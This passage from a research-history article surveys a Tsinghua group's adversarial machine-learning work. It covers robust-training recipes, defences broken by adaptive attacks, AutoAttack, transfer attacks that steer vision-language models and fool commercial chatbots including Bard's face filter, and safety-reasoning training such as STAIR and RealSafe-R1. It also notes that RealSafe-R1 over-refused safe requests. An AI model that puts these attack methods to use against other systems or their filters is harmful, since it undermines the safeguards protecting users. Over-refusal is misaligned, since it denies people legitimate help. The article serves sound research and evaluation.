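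They then checked 21 published methods and found little consistency in their training settings. Training ran for 30 to 300 passes through the data, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, a routine setting that pulls a network's weights toward zero during training.

To measure the effect, they varied the settings of one default recipe on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8. The default used a batch size of 128, weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 110 passes, with the learning rate cut tenfold after 100 passes and again after 105. They kept the checkpoint that performed best against a ten-step PGD attack. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, under that attack and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks.

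| Change from the default | No attack | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| Weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| Batch size 512 | 86.29 | 50.17 | – |
| Batch size 512, learning rate raised to match | 86.47 | 55.49 | – |
| Learning rate warmed up over 10 passes | 86.35 | 56.31 | 51.96 |
| Training attack stopped early | 88.29 | 56.06 | 50.19 |
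| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.09 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| Softplus activation | 86.60 | 56.44 | 52.70 |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode | 87.38 | 56.04 | 51.93 |

The lowest weight decay reduced robust accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD and 5.76 under AutoAttack, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. A researcher who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed this loss, which could easily hide the gain from a new method. Low weight decay made the models overfit sooner, but this was only part of the reason. When the team cut the learning rate before overfitting began, the higher weight decay still gave better robustness. Higher weight decay seems to leave more room between the images and the decision boundary.

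Most of the other settings mattered much less. Label smoothing, which moves some of the training target from the correct label to the others, added at most about a point. Softplus, a smooth replacement for the usual activation function, helped small networks more than large ones. Making the adversarial examples in evaluation mode, which uses stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics, mainly improved accuracy on ordinary images. Stopping the training attack early raised ordinary accuracy by two points, but it lowered robustness by half a point when measured with PGD and by two points when measured with AutoAttack.

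Pang and colleagues recommend a batch size of 128, weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, SGD with momentum, batch normalisation in evaluation mode and a network with residual connections. They suggest label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation as possible extras, and consider warm-up unnecessary.

As a check, they retrained TRADES with weight decay raised from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. On a larger Wide ResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.59% to 54.39%, and ordinary accuracy rose by about a point. This put TRADES, a 2019 method, back above every other model on the AutoAttack list trained without extra data. The previous best was the group's own hypersphere method at 53.74%, and its earlier lead over TRADES was smaller than the gain from changing this one routine setting.

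The recipe does not work in every setting. On ImageNet, Liu and his co-authors found that higher weight decay lowered a Swin transformer's robustness, they think because their data augmentation had already prevented overfitting. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, gave the biggest gain, 5.2 points.

### Defences that failed

The group's defences fared worse than its attacks. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) broke its prize-winning denoiser by running ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at a perturbation budget of 4. The group had claimed white-box robustness only against an attacker who did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini thought that claim was of little use, since any serious attacker would consider that a denoiser might be present.

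In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 recent defences, three of them led by Pang. They designed an adaptive attack for each, based on how it worked. The results for Pang's three are all on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity (ADP) | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Replacement for the softmax loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
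| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

ADP trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Its original evaluation stopped the attacks after only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

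The replacement loss trains a network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class. This made the scores so extreme that the usual attack loss gave poor gradients, and Tramèr's team succeeded by steering each image directly toward another class's point. The 24% in the table is the defence's accuracy under attack before they adapted the attack to it. Mixup inference blends the input with random other images and averages the predictions. The original evaluation averaged several finished attacks, none of which worked well. Averaging the gradient at each step worked much better, and left the defence barely ahead of the same model without it, at 42.5%.

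Su was not an author of any of these four defence papers. It would be unfair to read much into that, because Tramèr's team broke all 13 defences they chose, most of them by people with no link to Tsinghua. Su's involvement also did not guarantee a reliable result, since the hypersphere method, which he co-wrote, had a reported robust accuracy of 62.14%, more than eight points above its AutoAttack result.

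The group had some warning about ADP. Two months before Tramèr's paper, it posted a benchmark, co-authored by Pang, that measured ADP at 12.2% under I-FGSM. Plotting accuracy against attack steps would also have shown that the attacks in the original evaluation had not converged. The group's later work was more careful. *Bag of Tricks* reports AutoAttack results beside PGD for most settings and warns that label smoothing can hide gradients, and the ImageNet study uses AutoAttack for its main white-box curves.

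### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one is a query attack that needs no gradient. One of the PGD versions maximises a loss designed to cope with extreme scores:

−(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

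where z_y is the score for the correct label. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defence cannot weaken the attack merely by inflating them. The user has nothing to tune, which removes much of the scope for testing a defence too gently.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack, with more than 120 models. It became the standard instead of ARES. The Tsinghua researchers' own papers are good evidence of this: *Bag of Tricks* measured its success against the AutoAttack list, and Liu and his co-authors call RobustBench "widely used" and treat its best models as the ones to beat. ARES covers more kinds of attack and shows more about each model, but a leaderboard with one number per model is much easier to use. The field therefore settled on the kind of single number that Dong and his co-authors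 had warned about, though it was measured with a much stronger attack.

That figure is fairly reliable for adversarially trained models. The attack that won the white-box contest lowered accuracy by an average of only about 0.1 points more than AutoAttack did, using about a tenth of the forward passes. For unusual defences, AutoAttack is only a minimum test, since Tramèr and his co-authors argue that no automatic attack can replace one designed for the specific defence.

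Training on generated images later raised the scores. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang, Pang and others, without Su, trained classifiers on pictures from a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. They reached about 71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8, then the best result on RobustBench. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to about 74% in 2024. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), Su, Dong, Yang, Zhu, Huanran Chen and others instead used the diffusion model itself as the classifier. It tries each label and picks the one that best helps it remove noise from the picture. They reported about 76% against attacks adapted to the method, but outside researchers need to try to break a defence this unusual before its score can be trusted as much as one from ordinary adversarial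 training.

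## How far the methods spread

According to Tsinghua University's page on Dong, the momentum paper has more than 3,600 citations. The page is undated but mentions a 2025 conference, so the count is from 2025 or later. The page also states that platforms from Google, OpenAI and IBM list the momentum attack, that OpenAI used the work to evaluate its o1 model, and that the group's alignment method was applied to DeepSeek-R1. These claims all have some basis, but the ones about OpenAI and DeepSeek are easy to misread.

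### Citations, and several people called Hang Su

The paper's 3,600 citations show that people who work on adversarial examples know it, but are weaker evidence that it changed their work. Many researchers cite MI-FGSM because they need an older attack to beat or a standard one for testing a defence. Others cite a result in passing. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), for example, mentions the group's later test of Google's Bard chatbot in its review of earlier work.

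The field is also large. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes a talk by Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break several of the group's defences. He said of adversarial machine learning that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". With that many papers, a standard baseline collects citations whether or not anyone makes progress on the problem.

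Su's own citation total is even harder to interpret. According to his International Telecommunication Union biography, he has more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar. Google Scholar credits every author with all of a paper's citations, so the momentum paper adds the same number to the totals of all seven of its authors. Su's total also includes work unrelated to robustness. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Hang Su 0006*, lists papers on robot arms, on solving physics equations with neural networks, and on Grounding DINO, a system that finds objects in a picture from a written description.

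dblp adds "0006" to his name because it separates eleven researchers called Hang Su. ML Anthology combines researchers with that name in one entry, *Su, Hang*, which lists 123 publications. They include a 2015 paper on recognising three-dimensional shapes, by the Hang Su who was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and several on detecting logos, by the one at Queen Mary University of London. Counting citations from that list would credit the Tsinghua researcher with other people's work. dblp's list for him may also include a few papers by others, since it has a 2025 paper on radar images with none of his usual co-authors.

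### Attack libraries

Tsinghua does not name the platforms that list the momentum method. The most likely candidates are CleverHans, which researchers at Google and OpenAI helped build, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Both are free collections of attacks and defences.

Inclusion in a software library is better evidence of practical use than a citation, because anyone can then run the attack without writing it first. It probably also helps explain why MI-FGSM is still a common baseline years after stronger attacks appeared. But MI-FGSM was easy to add, since it changes one line of an attack that most such libraries already had, and inclusion doesn't show how often people run it.

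### Altered images and chatbots

In 2023 former and current members of the group used transfer attacks against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Such a model usually combines an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, with a language model, which writes the answer. Many developers use the same few public encoders or similar ones, so an attacker can develop attacks on the public ones.

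Zhao, Pang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make six open models give an answer that the attacker had chosen. Pang was by then at Sea AI Lab, Yang was a co-author from Tsinghua, and Su was not involved. The attacker starts with a target sentence and has an image generator draw it. He then changes the original photograph, within a small budget, so that a public encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as the drawing:

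maximise f(x′) · f(drawing), while x′ stays within the budget of x,

where f is the encoder and the dot measures how closely its two outputs match. If he can also query the target model, he sends it randomly altered copies of the picture, compares each answer with the target sentence, and uses the differences to estimate a gradient.

The table shows the average similarity between the answers and the target sentence, as scored by five text encoders. These scores are not success rates, and even an unaltered picture scores about 0.4.

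| Model | Unaltered picture | Transfer only | Transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Transfer alone had almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt, and most of the effect came from the queries. The researchers also tried matching the picture directly to the target sentence, without a drawing. This worked much better on the encoder the attacker had access to (0.570 against 0.302 on one version of CLIP) but worse on MiniGPT-4 (0.443 against 0.522). The momentum paper had described the same kind of overfitting to the attacker's own model.

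Commercial chatbots are harder to study, because outsiders know neither the model nor its filters. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, took 100 images from the 2017 NeurIPS contest and altered them with a budget of 16 out of 255. Su is the eighth of the paper's nine authors, just before Zhu. The attack pushes the picture's encoding as far as possible from the original on three public encoders at once:

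maximise Σ ‖f_i(x′) − f_i(x)‖², while ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

They then asked each chatbot to describe the picture and counted a success only if it got the main object wrong. A wrong colour or an invented detail did not count.

| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Image rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% |

With unaltered pictures, the error rate was between 0% and 4%. A second attack, which tried to make open vision-language models produce a chosen sentence, fooled Bard only 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do. They call Bard the most robust of the four, but its lead over Bing Chat is only four pictures out of 100, and Bing Chat rejected many more pictures.

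In a smaller trial on 20 images, examples built on one encoder fooled Bard on at most one image, while examples built on all three fooled it on four. These numbers are small, but they fit what the momentum paper had found about attacking several models together.

The team also attacked the filter that made Bard refuse pictures of faces. With a perturbation budget of 16, it got 4 of 100 high-resolution faces and 8 of 100 low-resolution ones past the filter. Doubling the budget raised the counts to 7 and 38, respectively. The paper concludes that Bard's defences are easy to evade, but that claim is too strong for the face filter.

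On its page, Tsinghua describes this work under the momentum method and calls it the first to break commercial models "such as GPT-4o and Gemini". The paper reports tests on earlier systems, GPT-4V and Bard, using a newer attack called SSA-CWA. This attack combines random changes to the image's frequencies with a search for perturbations that work similarly on every model the attacker has. The search method comes from the group's own 2024 conference paper, which Su co-wrote. The 2018 paper's clearest contribution was the practice of attacking several models at once.

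Neither 2023 attack does well on current models in a harder test. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses both as baselines against six closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker has to make the model respond to one picture as if it were another, and at the strictest threshold both attacks succeed 0.0% of the time. That does not mean the models are now safe from altered images. The group's Bard attack only had to produce a wrong answer, which is much easier than producing a particular one. The threshold is also so strict that even a more recent attack never succeeds more than 3.1% of the time.

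### What OpenAI used

OpenAI used one part of the group's work, the altered pictures from the Bard study, to test a version of o1. Zaremba and colleagues were studying whether a reasoning model becomes harder to fool when it uses more computation to think before answering. Most of their experiments used text, such as arithmetic problems with misleading instructions inserted. For the image experiment, they gave a vision version of o1 the Bard pictures, the unaltered originals, and a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers. They listed the possible labels in the prompt and asked for the right one.

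Accuracy on the altered pictures rose consistently with thinking time. It generally rose on the other two sets as well, so some of the gain may have come from better image recognition in general. The test was also fairly mild, because nobody adapted the perturbations to o1. Dong's team had made them on three public encoders, although OpenAI describes them as optimised for Bard. An attacker who built new pictures to fool o1 might have done better, and OpenAI's researchers name stronger image attacks as a subject for future work.

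Tsinghua's claim is therefore true if "the work" means the group's research on transfer attacks, but it misleads readers who take the phrase to mean the momentum method. A leading laboratory's choice of the group's pictures as one of its two sets of adversarial images is still better evidence of influence than a citation. The laboratory could use them easily because the group had published them.

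Later research has narrowed OpenAI's finding about thinking time. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models could also benefit from more thinking, but that it made models less robust when an attacker had access to the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. If so, thinking time supplements the older kind of defence but does not replace it.

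### From altered images to the safety of large models

By 2024 adversarial images were only a small part of what the group tested. In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared 21 vision-language models, four of them proprietary, on truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Only two of the benchmark's 32 tasks use adversarial images. Su is a co-author. Yichi Zhang and Dong led the project, and Dong and Zhu were the corresponding authors.

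On the adversarial tasks, transfer attacks caused a familiar drop in accuracy, with most models describing simple objects correctly more than 90% of the time before an attack and less than 20% of the time after one. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, two open models with unusual image encoders, held up much better, but that protection can disappear if the attacker also uses their encoders to develop the attack.

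A more original idea was to attach a picture to a text question and see whether the answer changed. In one task, models had to respond to requests for private information mentioned earlier in a conversation. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each of two models refused.

| Model | Text only | With an unrelated picture | With a related picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
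| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100.0 | 66.8 | 24.0 |

The researchers think that training on images can undo some of a language model's safety training. As evidence, they compare two models built on Llama 2. MiniGPT-4's developers froze the language model while adding vision, but mPLUG-Owl2's did not. mPLUG-Owl2 was much better at recognising risks in pictures (81% against 43%), but it never refused to describe the pornographic and violent images, while MiniGPT-4 refused 34% of the time. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that image training caused the difference. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2025 extension which Su also co-wrote, adds a comparison of methods for reducing these risks.

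### Teaching a model to reason about safety

The group next changed how a language model decides to refuse. In *STAIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse without examining the request, so requests with a disguised purpose get through. Their method trains the model to examine a request step by step before it answers.

Training begins with about 20,000 examples that GPT-4o has rewritten as numbered reasoning steps. The model then generates its own training data. For each request it tries several possible next steps, follows them to a final answer, and rates that answer for helpfulness H and safety S, each from −1 to 1. The reward is

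R = S·H + 2S = S·(H + 2).

Because H + 2 is always positive, any safe answer gets a positive reward and any unsafe answer a negative one. A fully safe and helpful answer scores 3, and a safe but useless refusal scores 1. Among unsafe answers, more helpful ones score lower, so a useless one scores −1 and detailed instructions for doing harm score −3. The researchers pass these rewards back to the steps that led to each answer, train the model to prefer the better steps, and repeat the process three times. They can also use the same data to train a separate scoring model that picks the best of several answers when the system is in use.

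The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The StrongReject scores rate safety from 0 to 1 under two known methods of disguising harmful requests. The WildChat column gives the share of highly toxic requests the model refused. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness by how often the model's answers beat GPT-4's.

| Version | StrongReject | WildChat | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% |
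| SACPO, the best rival method | 0.73 | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| STAIR after the GPT-4o examples | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% |
| STAIR after three rounds | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% |

Picking the best of several answers raised the StrongReject score to 0.94, level with Claude 3.5. The training also made the model more helpful, which is unusual for safety training and probably the paper's most interesting result. However, about half the gain on StrongReject came from the first stage, which used examples written by a stronger model. The final model also failed to refuse about 30% of the toxic WildChat requests.

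The evaluation of STAIR used two ways of disguising requests that predate it, so the scores do not measure how well it would resist an adaptive attack on its reasoning. The evaluations of the group's older defences had the same weakness.

### The DeepSeek claim

DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rates the model's built-in safety as moderate and acknowledges that disguised requests can extract dangerous information from it. STAIR also tested R1, but only for comparison, and R1 scored 0.31 on the StrongReject test.

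When Tsinghua says it applied its method to R1, it is referring to a separate set of models called RealSafe-R1. In a talk on *STAIR*, Dong said that his group had built them on DeepSeek-R1 and aligned them using the STAIR framework. The group started from smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. RealSafe-R1-7B, for example, is based on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained in this way, according to the model's Hugging Face download page.

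The training was also simpler than STAIR's. According to *RealSafe-R1*, the team gave R1 instructions on when to refuse, had it write 15,000 examples of reasoning about safety, and then trained the smaller models to imitate them. This method keeps STAIR's central idea, that a model should reason about risk before it answers, but drops the search and the repeated rounds of self-improvement.

The resulting models were safer and could still do mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.00 for harmfulness on undisguised harmful requests, compared with 0.19 for SafeChain, another safety-trained version of the same model. It also did better than SafeChain on two mathematics tests. But *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the models also refused more safe requests, which makes them less useful.

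The authors work at Tsinghua, the Beijing company RealAI, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University. Su is not one of the authors. None of them is listed at DeepSeek, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek took part or used the method in its own model.

### Su's share of the newer work

Su has had a smaller part in Dong's recent research than in Dong's doctoral work. Su co-wrote six of the twelve 2025 papers on Dong's publication list. Five of these are about vision, mostly robustness to altered images or objects, and one is about false statements by language models. He did not co-write STAIR or Dong's three NeurIPS papers from that year.

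Su himself has still moved toward large models. He was first author of a 2025 survey of security risks in AI agents, with Dong and Zhu among his co-authors. He and Dong also co-wrote two 2026 papers on reasoning models. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, which ML Anthology lists for the ICLR conference, covers the same subject as STAIR and has the same first author, Yichi Zhang. Su, Dong and Zhu are its last three authors.

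The other, *Reasoning as State Transition*, analyzes how reasoning develops inside language models, a subject close to Su's old interest in interpretability. dblp lists Siyuan Zhang, who also worked on STAIR, as its first author. Dong is second to last, Su is last, and Zhu is not an author. The same is true of the 2025 paper on false statements, which Siyuan Zhang also led. Su was probably the senior adviser on both.
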